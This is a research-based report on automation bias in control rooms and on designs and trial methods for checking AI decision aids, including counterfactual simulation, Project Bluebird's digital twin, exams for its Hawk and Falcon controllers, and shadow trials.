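**High workload** tends to make people accept more advice. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that complacency arises when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. At Shannon, controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of recommendations in complex traffic and 57.0 per cent in simple traffic. Westin suspects that under time pressure they did not evaluate the advice fully. But accepting more advice can also be sensible. When a controller has a dozen aircraft to look after, a workable solution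 now may be better than a slightly better one in ten seconds. Because all the advice was workable, we cannot tell from the experiment whether controllers lowered their threshold for accepting advice or became worse at telling good advice from bad.

A more reliable aid causes fewer errors, but operators will probably catch a smaller share of those that remain. Parasuraman and Riley list the reliability and consistency of automation among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. If an operator receives 20 recommendations a shift and 2 per cent are wrong, a wrong one comes along every two or three shifts. If the maker improves the aid until only 0.02 per cent are wrong, the operator meets one every 250 shifts, which is more than a year's work for most people. The operator then gets almost no practice at spotting errors, and the long record of good advice is a reason to stop looking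 for them.

Frequent false alarms make people less likely to trust an aid, as the Copenhagen dispatchers' doubts suggest. Only a more accurate aid can reduce both false alarms and missed cases. Designers can reduce false alarms alone by making an aid flag only the clearest cases, but it will then miss more real cases, and operators who rely on it to alert them may miss them too.

Experience in the job offers only limited protection against bad advice. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove them. Layton's pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and their performance had no apparent relation to their experience. In the experiments with Swedish controllers, the experienced ones accepted 19 of 20 recommendations and the trainees 26 of 36, although the two groups had different displays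 and instructions. Experience can also make people reluctant to reject advice if they have seen colleagues blamed for an override that went badly.

Knowing where a particular aid is weak may help more than general experience. In an FAA experiment described in *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools* (Woroch and Zingale, 2019), novices rerouted aircraft around storms with a tool that recommended routes. Those given extra training on when the recommendations would be more or less useful made better use of the tool, particularly under high workload. In a follow-up with two groups of eight, hands-on training produced no better results overall than slides, though it did help in the first practice scenario. Woroch and Zingale think first impressions may matter, because people may abandon a tool that seems difficult or unhelpful at the start. Their participants were not professionals, but the American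 supervisors who check the radar scopes for aircraft missing from their traffic monitor already use what they know about that aid's weaknesses.

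## Does deciding before seeing the advice keep judgement independent?

An operator who decides before seeing the aid's advice has an answer to compare it with. That answer is an independent judgement, meaning that the operator formed it from their own reading of the evidence and did not copy any errors from the aid. Once the advice appears, though, the operator has to choose between two answers, and people often choose badly.

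### What a second judgement is worth

Suppose an operator errs in 5 per cent of cases and a machine in 4 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. Both err in 0.2 per cent of cases (0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002). In another 8.6 per cent, only one errs, and the disagreement is a warning to look again. An operator who always copies the machine errs in 4 per cent of cases and gets no warnings, so the second check adds nothing. If the operator copies the machine in even one case in ten, the share of cases in which both err nearly triples, to 0.58 per cent.

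The operator and the machine can also err on the same cases when neither copies the other. A faulty sensor misleads both, a model trained on operators' past decisions learns their mistakes, and some cases are hard for everyone. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, both err in about 1.5 per cent of cases, seven times as often as when the errors are unrelated.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found a large overlap in ten datasets of two-way choices, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. When the AI was wrong and one person was right, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer was also right only 47 per cent of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person gave the same answer as the AI 71 per cent of the time.

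### Committing to an answer first

In the simplest arrangement, the operator records a decision, then sees the advice and may change it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes an early test of this and two similar designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the ingredient correctly three times in four, suggested replacements and explained them. Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others had to either answer first, press a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

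When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. People using the three designs meant to make them think first followed it 48 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time. People with no AI found the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time on the same questions, so the designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Across all the questions, including those where the advice was good, the designs did not improve accuracy. They also did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer committing to an answer first over simply waiting for the advice.

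People who have committed to an answer may also cling to it. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people whose own answer conflicted with the AI's rejected the AI's answer 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong, but also 66 per cent of the time when it was right. Their sensitivity (*d′*) in these disagreements was therefore only about 0.43. Experts can do this too. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing an AI's opinion made less use of it, although the AI was more accurate.

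The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were more willing to change their answers. On average, their final estimates were about halfway between their first estimates and the AI's, and time pressure made them rely more on the AI. People can compromise on a numerical estimate, but not on a yes-or-no answer. Control room operators make both kinds of decision. Averaging two forecasts of the load on a line may be sensible, but a controller who plans to turn an aircraft left cannot compromise with an aid that recommends turning it right.

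Berger and colleagues suggest having a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person decides without knowing what the AI recommended. The researchers simulated this by recombining more than 41,000 recorded decisions. The method beat giving one person the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person was needed in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

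The gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. When the AI was wrong, this arrangement was 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. That is a serious drawback in a control room, where following one bad plan may do more harm than refusing several good ones.

### Advice on request and delayed advice

When advice comes only on request, operators work alone until they want help. TenneT's operators already do something like this when they look for the congested hours before opening the list of plans. This may protect independent judgement less than it seems to. In Layton's route-planning experiment, pilots who had to ask the program for a route chose the poor one it suggested almost as often as pilots who saw it immediately.

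*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) simulates a stricter version, in which a person works on every case alone and consults the AI only when unsure. The results were encouraging, particularly when the person and the AI had different strengths, but the simulation did not count the extra work. The rule also does not help someone who is confident and wrong. The operators in Ohio were sure that their network was normal, so they would have had no reason to consult the AI.

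A delay makes everyone wait, but it helps only if they use the time to think. It can also make the advice come too late to be useful. If the Copenhagen software had held its alerts back for 30 seconds, many would have given dispatchers information they already had, because dispatchers who saw no alert were only 22 seconds behind the model on average.

### Comments on the operator's plan

With a critiquing aid, the operator proposes a diagnosis or plan and the aid then points out problems with it. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested one with medical technologists who had to identify antibodies in blood. Across four cases, technologists with the aid made fewer wrong diagnoses than those without it. A difference this large would arise by chance fewer than five times in a million.

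The technologists with the aid also tended to do better on a case that the program's knowledge did not fully cover. People usually struggle to recover from an aid's faulty reasoning in such cases. Guerlain and colleagues think the technologists did better because they did the task themselves, which gave them a basis for judging the program's comments. But the result on that case was only a trend, and the comparison group had no aid at all. The experiment therefore shows that critiquing can help, but not that it works better than a recommendation.

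Critiquing can also work when time is short. *Critiquing* (1996), a doctoral dissertation, describes TraumaTIQ, a program that checks a physician's plan for an injured patient during treatment and tries to flag errors before they do harm. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, points out in an introduction to such systems that they can operate with limited knowledge. A program can warn that a switching plan would overload a line even if it cannot devise a better one.

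Control rooms already have aids of this kind, such as the "what-if" probes in air traffic control. Their main weakness is that they cannot help an operator who has no plan. Operators may also take a lack of comments as approval, even if the aid did not check the faulty part of the plan.

### Evidence for several options

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed replacing the single recommendation with "evaluative AI". The aid may filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the person chooses which to examine and asks the aid for the evidence for and against each.

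Le, Miller and colleagues tested a simple version with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The table compares three displays.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with the model when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and the evidence about it | 74% | 18% | 17.9 minutes |
| The same evidence with the recommendation hidden | 54% | 41% | 18.6 minutes |
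| Evidence for and against all three prices, no recommendation | 53% | 24% | 18.1 minutes |

When people saw the evidence for every option, they agreed with the model's mistakes much less often, though they also disagreed with it somewhat more often when it was right. They took no longer, and their probability estimates were slightly better. But the researchers had chosen the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. If the same rates applied to 10,000 recommendations of which 200 were wrong, operators would accept about 41 fewer wrong recommendations and reject about 650 more right ones. People would probably behave differently with such a reliable aid, but the calculation shows how much the benefit depends on the aid's error rate.

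Evidence from a model also depends on the model. One house belonged in the high price band, but all the evidence favoured medium, and every participant chose medium.

A second experiment found no benefit. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Those who could open the evidence for and against were no more accurate than those who saw only a recommendation. They took about 52 seconds per stranger instead of 41, though they did not report a higher workload. Only 57 of the 91 people in that group opened evidence in every round, whereas Le's participants saw it without asking. This may explain part of the difference between the two results.

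Kornowicz also asked people how they had decided. Those with no AI mentioned an average of 3.1 characteristics of the strangers, such as age or education, while those who could open the evidence mentioned 1.6. It seems that even an aid that recommends nothing can lead people to use less of the original information.

A plain list of options can steer people too. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), some clinicians saw an AI's "options to consider" before choosing a treatment plan. When the listed options were good, the share choosing one of them rose from 29.7 per cent without advice to 57.2 per cent. When the options were poor, it rose from 1.8 to 17.8 per cent. Other clinicians saw options to avoid, and when the AI wrongly warned against a good plan, the share choosing it fell from 15.5 to 4.1 per cent. Operators comparing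 plans in a tool such as GridOptions may likewise favour whatever is on the list, though the tool's evidence about each plan could help them spot the poor ones.

### Explanations and confidence displays

Designers often add an explanation to a recommendation so that people can spot faulty reasoning. Berger and colleagues examined 16 versions of explained advice and found no consistent improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. In one dataset, dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice.

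Explanations can even make people less discerning. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on an AI more, mostly when its predictions were wrong, and did not improve accuracy. The most persuasive explanations also made people much slower. These analyses were exploratory, but they fit Buçinca and colleagues' argument that people tend to treat an explanation as a general sign of the AI's competence instead of checking its content. Making people think about the explanation may help. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved the accuracy of diabetes predictions.

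*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) presents confidence displays as more promising, citing several studies in which they helped people decide when to rely on an AI. The displays work only if the stated confidence matches the aid's accuracy, so that advice given with 90 per cent confidence is right nine times in ten. A model may be confident and wrong when the network is in a state unlike any in its training data, which is when the operator most needs a warning. In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

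### How much time each arrangement needs

Diagnosing a problem before seeing the advice takes time. The AEMO operator needed two and a half minutes to diagnose one tripped line. At that rate, an operator who made a separate diagnosis before each of 20 recommendations in a shift would spend 50 minutes on diagnosis. The operator would do some of that work anyway, but for routine advice, diagnosing first could take as much time as the aid saves.

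People also tend to dislike the effort. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the think-first designs as more complex, and those who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like it less. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 test answers. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance and trust. Evaluative AI has a similar problem. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

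An operator can work out how much time there is to think before deciding. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) describe the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If a line will disconnect at 15:20 and the remedy takes eight minutes, the operator must decide by 15:12. An operator who notices the overload at 15:05 has seven minutes, which is enough to make a quick diagnosis before looking at the advice but probably not to work out a complete plan.

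The table sorts some control room tasks by the time available. The matches are inferences from the experiments above, which mostly involved other kinds of work.

| Time available | Examples | Arrangements that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Two aircraft about to come too close; a possible cardiac arrest on the telephone | Immediate advice, compared with a plan the operator prepared earlier |
| Minutes | An overloaded line; a sudden staff shortage in air traffic control | A quick diagnosis before the advice, or a critique of the operator's plan |
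| Hours | Congestion forecast for tomorrow; a planned closure of airspace | A full plan before the advice, evidence for several options, or a second person to settle disagreements |

When there are hours to decide, a second person can work separately and compare conclusions afterwards. This is harder when there are only minutes and the machine can act as well as advise. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* describes an operator and an AI working in parallel on the same task, where each needs information about what the other is doing. This limits how independent their judgements can be.

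An operator who has only seconds to act needs to have thought beforehand. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulator with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose an airport for an emergency landing or diversion. One version of their system recommended airports once an emergency began. Another only highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, and a third did both. In a scenario where a passenger had a heart attack, eight pilots who had the highlights used a plan they had prepared during normal flight. Six of the pilots with both kinds of help used the recommendation to confirm a choice they had already made, compared with two of those who had only recommendations. Pilots with both also decided faster, though the groups were small. Grid operators could prepare similarly by deciding during a quiet hour what they would do if the most heavily loaded line tripped.

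## How can a trial compare two decisions when only one is carried out?

When an operator and a machine decide separately about the same event, only the operator's decision takes effect. That decision changes what happens next, so researchers can't see what the machine's decision would have led to. Trials deal with this in different ways, some of which expose people to the machine's mistakes more than others. The risk is lowest in trials that use old records and highest in those that show the machine's advice to operators at work.

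### Running the machine on past records

In a replay, the machine receives records of past events, and researchers compare its decisions with what the operators did. Nobody is at risk, and a few days of computing can cover years of work, including rare emergencies. A replay soon reveals a machine that crashes, breaks a rule or recommends using a line that is out of service. A replay can also make a machine look better than it is. Records often contain later corrections that the operators did not have, and the machine may take an hour over a decision that an operator had to make in a minute.

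A deeper problem is that, after the first disagreement, the machine is advising on traffic that the controller's decision has changed. Suppose that at 10:00 aircraft A is climbing from 30,000 to 36,000 feet and will cross the path of aircraft B, which is level at 34,000. The controller turns B to the right and lets A climb. The machine would have stopped A's climb at 33,000 feet until the two had passed. Both plans keep A and B apart. By 10:04, B's new heading is taking it towards aircraft C, and the machine, which receives the recorded positions, recommends turning C.

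If the machine had been in control, B would have stayed on its route and might never have come near C, so the recommendation at 10:04 concerns a problem that the machine might have avoided. Anyone who counts instructions would blame the machine for one it might not have needed. Several of the disagreements counted might also come from a single difference of plan. The error can favour the machine too. If the controller has just resolved a difficult conflict, the machine starts with orderly traffic that it might not have achieved itself.

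How much this matters depends on the machine's intended job. A machine meant to control traffic alone would face only situations that followed from its own decisions, so a replay tests it on the wrong traffic. An aid that gives parallel advice has to work with traffic that a person has shaped. The recommendation about C is therefore a fair test of the aid's advice at 10:04, but it is poor evidence about whose plan was better at 10:00.

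### The outcome that never happened

An operator's intervention often prevents the event that would have shown which decision was right. If a controller turns an aircraft and no conflict follows, the turn may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary.

Suppose a decision aid for a power grid warns of 100 overloads in a year. The operators reconfigure the network in 60 cases, and no line overloads. They leave the network alone in the other 40, and a line overloads in 10 of them. If researchers treat every warning without an overload as a false alarm, they will conclude that the aid was right 10 per cent of the time. If they count only the 40 cases that the operators left alone, they will conclude that it was right 25 per cent of the time. But the operators probably acted on the warnings that looked most serious, so a line might have overloaded in many of those 60 cases if they had done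 nothing. The aid could have been right anywhere from 10 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on how many of those overloads the operators prevented.

Hospital records also lack the outcomes of decisions that were not carried out. In 2015, the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model trained on such records that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. Hospitals had usually sent the patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than the others. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home might have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

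If the machine would have intervened and the operator did not, the records at least show what doing nothing led to, but that outcome is missing if the operator intervened and the machine would have waited.

### Resetting and branching

One remedy is to score the machine only at reset points, when researchers reset its version of events to match the real one. In the air traffic example, they would score the decisions at 10:00, ignore what follows, and reset the machine at, say, 10:10, with every aircraft where the controller had put it. Both decisions in each scored pair are then about the same traffic.

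The interval between resets involves a trade-off. Controllers often position an aircraft early so that it can climb ten minutes later. A machine that is reset every two minutes can never finish such a plan, so planning ahead would not improve its results in the trial. With longer intervals the machine can carry out its plans, but the two versions of the traffic have more time to diverge.

Researchers can also simulate both decisions from the same starting point. They record everything relevant at 10:00, including positions, speeds, routes and the instructions already in force, and start two simulations from that record. In one, B turns right, and in the other, A stops its climb. They then compare how close any aircraft come to each other, how much farther they fly and how many more instructions they need.

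Simulating both decisions is better than comparing a simulation of the machine's decision with what really happened after the controller's. If the simulator makes every aircraft climb too fast, the error affects both simulations, and much of it may cancel out. Researchers can also run each simulation hundreds of times with different winds, climb rates and pilot delays, because a plan that usually works may still fail one time in fifty.

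Researchers have to decide who, if anyone, controls the simulated traffic after the first instruction. If the machine controls it in both branches, it may not carry out the rest of the controller's plan as intended. People can control both branches instead, but that takes a lot of their time. Researchers can also issue no more instructions, which tests whether each decision leaves the traffic safe by itself.

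Project Bluebird has built a simulator that can be used in this way. The project is a British research partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which provides most of the UK's air traffic control. More than 40 experts work on it, according to NATS's *Project Bluebird*. The simulator, a "digital twin" of the airspace above London and much of the rest of England and Wales, draws on operational data, including records of more than 20 million flights.

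*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin that replays real traffic outside a sector the user selects. When an aircraft comes under that sector's control, the twin stops replaying its recorded path and simulates its movement, so the aircraft responds to the machine's instructions. The twin continues to simulate the aircraft until it leaves the airspace.

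When the machine controls one sector and recorded traffic is replayed in the neighbouring ones, it receives realistic incoming traffic and its decisions have consequences. But the replayed traffic cannot react to what the machine does. It may also reflect requests from the real controller, who could have telephoned a neighbour to have an aircraft delivered lower. To get around this, the twin lets people control the neighbouring sectors during a run.

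### Checking the simulator

A branch can mislead if the simulator is inaccurate. To measure the simulator's error, researchers can start it from a logged state, issue the recorded instructions at the recorded times, and see how far the simulated aircraft stray from the recorded paths.

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that Bluebird did this with exercises from NATS's training college. The table shows the results for the three exercises the project used as an exam for its machines.

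| Exercise | Trainee runs compared | Average horizontal error | Average vertical error | Aircraft within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet | 97.9% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet | 92.1% |

The limits were 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically. College instructors had suggested them, judging that errors within these limits were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. The researchers checked by hand the aircraft that exceeded them. Each limit is half the legal minimum separation, so the largest allowed errors for two aircraft, in opposite directions, could add up to the full minimum. The average errors were far smaller.

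These figures measure how closely one simulator copies another. Real aircraft are harder to predict, because controllers and researchers do not know exactly how heavy each one is or how its crew will fly it. Pepper and colleagues tested the twin on a week of real traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, its predicted rate of descent was wrong by an average of 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard industry model. A persistent error of 566 feet per minute would put the predicted altitude off by 1,000 feet, the minimum vertical separation, in less than two minutes. One simulated run therefore cannot establish whether two descending aircraft would have stayed far enough apart when the margin is small.

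The twin can also generate a range of plausible paths for each aircraft. Pepper and colleagues compared how long simulated and real 737-800s took to finish descending. When they sorted each set of times from shortest to longest and matched them in order, the times differed by about 32 seconds on average. This shows that the twin reproduces the variety of real descents fairly well, but not that it can predict a particular flight. The twin does not yet use live radar to detect, for example, that one aircraft is climbing more slowly than others of its type.

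An error in the input data can look like an error in the prediction. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a controller tells a pilot to descend when ready, but the system records an order to descend now, so the simulated aircraft starts its descent too early. The team uses radar data to measure how long the pilot waited and corrects the record.

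Keane and colleagues separate the twin's errors in representing traffic from its errors in prediction. They measure the first by comparing the original data with the twin's replay, and the second by comparing the replay with the simulated paths. The twin does not represent everything controllers do. It does not yet support holding patterns or conditional instructions, and it treats an instruction to fly at or above a certain speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. The team does not yet claim to have shown that the twin is accurate enough for its intended uses.

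### An exam for machines

In a full simulator run, the machine controls the traffic from start to finish, so its earlier decisions affect the traffic it has to handle later. Researchers can include emergencies too dangerous to stage in reality. But a simulator contains only the difficulties its designers thought to include, and researchers still need a way to judge the results.

Bluebird addressed this by giving its machines the exam that trainee controllers take. New trainees at NATS take a five-month basic course that follows requirements set by the UK's aviation regulator. They work through about 30 simulator exercises in an imaginary sector called Medway and then take an exam on exercises they have not seen. Over a year, the project held workshops with controllers and instructors to adapt the course for software.

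The adapted exam covers four of the course's six areas of competence:

- Safety means keeping aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and giving instructions that ensure they will stay apart.
- Controlling means instructing aircraft accurately and in good time.
- Planning means seeing future conflicts and preparing for them.
- Coordination means delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed.

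The project left out communication because the machines send instructions through software instead of speaking to pilots. It also left out human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake, and simplified coordination by fixing the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance.

Two machines, Hawk and Falcon, took the exam. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers wrote from training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon gives each aircraft a planned path and repeatedly adjusts the paths to search for a safe and efficient combination. Each machine controlled three half-hour exercises while an instructor watched, graded each area on a four-point scale and wrote a report. A certified assessor then read the reports together and decided whether each area was satisfactory. A pass requires a satisfactory result in every area.

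| Machine and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Both machines failed in January. Falcon passed coordination because its developers had required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. Hawk missed agreed exit levels three times, once by enough to involve two other sectors. Its developers used the instructors' comments to make it detect conflicts earlier, position aircraft in advance and give more priority to exit levels. In August, every aircraft under Hawk's control reached the agreed level, and it failed only on safety.

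Hawk's improvement may be less general than the grades suggest. Carvell and colleagues describe one set of three exam exercises, so Hawk seems to have retaken the same exam after its developers had read detailed feedback on it. Testing Hawk on new exercises would show how much of the improvement carries over to them.

Neither machine let two aircraft come closer than the minimum, so a trial that counted only losses of separation would have given both a perfect score. But the assessor reported "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured" for Falcon, and the comments on Hawk listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

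The course teaches controllers to give instructions that keep aircraft safe even if no further instruction follows. Suppose one aircraft must climb through the level of another. A machine might predict that the two will pass six miles apart and clear the first to climb all the way. But if the pilot responds late or the wind differs from the forecast, the gap could shrink below five miles, and the controller might be busy elsewhere or unable to reach the pilot. A controller who follows the course would stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until they had passed, or turn one of them to guarantee the gap.

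Judging how a machine works therefore reveals faults that its results do not. This matters most when bad outcomes are rare. We would expect a good controller to go ninety minutes without a loss of separation, but it would not be surprising if a controller who caused one every hour or two did the same.

Such judgements are useful only if instructors broadly agree. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently mark each of 19 half-hour runs, some performed by trainees and others by machines. The average rank correlation between instructors (Spearman's rho) was 0.59, and an overall measure of agreement (Kendall's W) was 0.64. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement. The instructors marked machines about as consistently as they marked trainees.

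Passing the exam shows only limited skill, since trainees take it early in their careers and are still far from a licence when they pass. Pepper and colleagues write that Bluebird's machines are already close to human performance in routine situations. But in sessions described by Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, working controllers watched Hawk and Falcon run a simulated sector and often judged that they fell short of good controlling. For example, Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because another was catching it up at 12 knots, a speed the controllers called "basically nothing". At 12 knots, the gap closes by only one mile every five minutes.

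### Live shadow mode

Hospitals call a live shadow mode trial a silent trial. A model receives the records of current patients, but the staff treating them do not see its predictions. Hospitals use these trials mainly to check whether a model that did well on past records still works on live ones, where test results arrive late, some measurements are missing and staff may have changed how they record things.

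Control rooms face similar problems. Keane and colleagues plan to compare Bluebird's live data with the historical record for the same period, and to trigger a warning if the live data lags too far behind. They would also monitor whether the traffic stays within the conditions they built the twin for. For past traffic, the twin can use winds that meteorologists later reconstructed from observations, but for live traffic it has only the forecast.

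With live data, the machine also has to keep up in real time. This mattered in the January exam, even though its traffic was simulated. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the trade association for air traffic services, NATS's Richard Cannon says the team had to limit how far ahead one machine planned so that it could keep pace with the exam. It then sometimes struggled with long-term planning and failed. A replay that let it run slowly would not have revealed this weakness.

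Shadow mode does not solve the problem of diverging traffic. If the machine receives the real positions throughout, it is always responding to the results of the controller's decisions. If it controls a simulated copy, its traffic gradually diverges from the real traffic, and comparing individual instructions soon becomes meaningless. Researchers can still compare totals, such as distance flown or number of instructions, but only the machine's totals include the simulator's error.

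A trial also has no outcome for a decision that nobody carried out. In the Copenhagen trial, the dispatcher's judgement did not affect whether the patient had a cardiac arrest, so Blomberg and colleagues could check the model's hidden alerts against what had actually happened. A warning of an overload or a conflict is harder to score, because the operator can prevent the event.

Bluebird planned to run its own live shadow trial in 2026. Aaron Karp and Ben Iannotta described the plan in *Aerospace America* before the live data link was complete. Data would flow one way, from the operations building at Swanwick, in the south of England, to the twin. A machine would instruct the simulated aircraft while the controllers on duty directed the real ones, and researchers would compare the machine's performance with the controllers'.

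The project had already held preparatory trials with past traffic. In the first, a machine controlled the London Middle sector, from 20,000 to 30,000 feet, while human controllers handled the sector above it. The controllers afterwards commented on the machine's work. The Turing Institute called the results "promising". The controllers also pointed out unrealistic features of the twin, such as a sector with the wrong shape.

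No results from the live trial appear to have been published by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the trial took place. Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* reported that the project was due to end in 2026. Early that year, Keane and colleagues wrote that they had recently gained access to live data, and they still described the trial as an aim. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), published in March, announces two awards for the project but does not mention a shadow trial. The sessions that Procter and colleagues reported in November used simulated traffic. The exam is therefore still the strongest published evidence about Bluebird's machines, and none of the published evidence compares them with controllers handling the same live traffic.

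Even a successful shadow trial would not show that a machine can advise a controller. The trial aimed to see how far a machine could get as an independent controller, although the Turing Institute expected more modest uses in the short to medium term, such as decision support. Success in a simulated copy would show that the machine can manage traffic it has arranged itself. To advise a controller, it would also have to interpret a plan the controller is already carrying out.

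### Keeping the comparison independent

If operators see or hear about the machine's choices, their own decisions no longer provide an independent comparison, a problem called contamination. A controller might glance at a researcher's screen, or hear from a colleague that the machine always stops one aircraft's climb instead of turning the other aircraft. If the controller then starts doing the same, the trial will record more agreement, which could be mistaken for evidence that the machine is good.

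Bluebird's one-way data link stops the machine's instructions from reaching the operations room electronically, but people can still talk about them. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed two British operations rooms, where controllers work in regular teams called watches. Controllers on a watch learn from one another when a tool needs checking, and adjust their style to suit whoever is working beside them. This is good for safety, but it also means what one controller knows about a machine may soon reach the whole watch.

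The controllers who know a machine best are often those who helped to develop or evaluate it. Their comments are valuable because they can explain why a controller and the machine disagreed, while a log shows only how often they did. But a controller who has spent an afternoon watching Hawk has some idea of what it would do next, so those running a shadow trial should use other controllers for the comparison. They should also keep the machine's decisions from everyone on duty until the trial ends, and then ask the controllers what they had heard about the machine.

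Experts can influence the machine too. Hawk's rules come partly from interviews with experts, so when Hawk and a controller agree, both may reflect the same teaching. Their agreement shows that Hawk reproduces the usual method, but it is weak evidence that the method was right in that case. Falcon searches for its own plans, so its agreement with a controller might mean more, though the same bad data could still lead both to the wrong answer.

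Knowing about a trial can also change behaviour. Controllers who expect researchers to compare them with a machine may work more carefully than usual, or choose the textbook solution over the quicker one they normally prefer. A long trial helps, because few people can keep this up for months.

### Showing the advice on some shifts and not others

Operators never see the advice in a shadow trial, so researchers have to show them some of it to find out whether it helps. Choosing at random what to show also helps researchers estimate the missing outcomes. Suppose the grid aid again produces 100 warnings and operators see a random 50. The two groups should be about equally serious, so the overloads that follow the hidden warnings show roughly what would have happened in the other group if operators had not seen those either. Researchers still cannot tell who was right in any one case, but they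 can estimate the average effect of showing the warnings.

The Copenhagen researchers randomized each flagged call separately. This produces many comparisons quickly, but what a dispatcher learns from one alert may affect how they handle the next call. Randomizing whole shifts reduces this problem, and randomizing whole teams reduces it further. But a trial of six teams has only six independent units, no matter how many decisions each team makes.

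In air traffic control, advice given to one controller can also affect the comparison group. If the advice leads that controller to deliver aircraft higher or earlier, the next sector receives different traffic even if its controller never sees any advice. Researchers can reduce this effect by giving a whole group of neighbouring sectors the advice on the same shifts.

In a crossover trial, each team works for some periods with the advice and for others without it, in random order. Researchers compare each team with itself, so differences in skill between teams do not distort the result. But the effects of one period can carry over into the next. Suppose the advice raises the share of good decisions from 80 to 90 per cent, and operators remember enough of it to reach 85 per cent in the periods without it. The trial will then show an improvement of five points instead of ten.

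Carry-over can also exaggerate the aid's benefit. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors found adenomas more often with the aid than without it during the same months, but both rates were lower than the rate before the aid was introduced. A crossover trial with no measurements from before the aid could not detect that fall, whatever its cause.

Researchers often leave a gap between the periods of a crossover trial to let the effects of the first one fade. After a few weeks, operators may stop glancing at where the advice used to appear, but they will not forget a useful plan and may not regain a skill they have lost. Crossover trials are therefore better for studying immediate effects, such as speed or workload, than for studying skill.

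With a stepped introduction, every team starts without the advice and receives it on a different, randomly chosen date. Six control rooms might all work without an aid in January and February, then receive it one at a time, every two months from March to the following January. If a storm in June caused a week of bad decisions, it would affect rooms with and without the aid, so researchers would be less likely to blame the aid. The Polish study had no such protection when the national screening programme stopped just after the study's centres introduced their aid.

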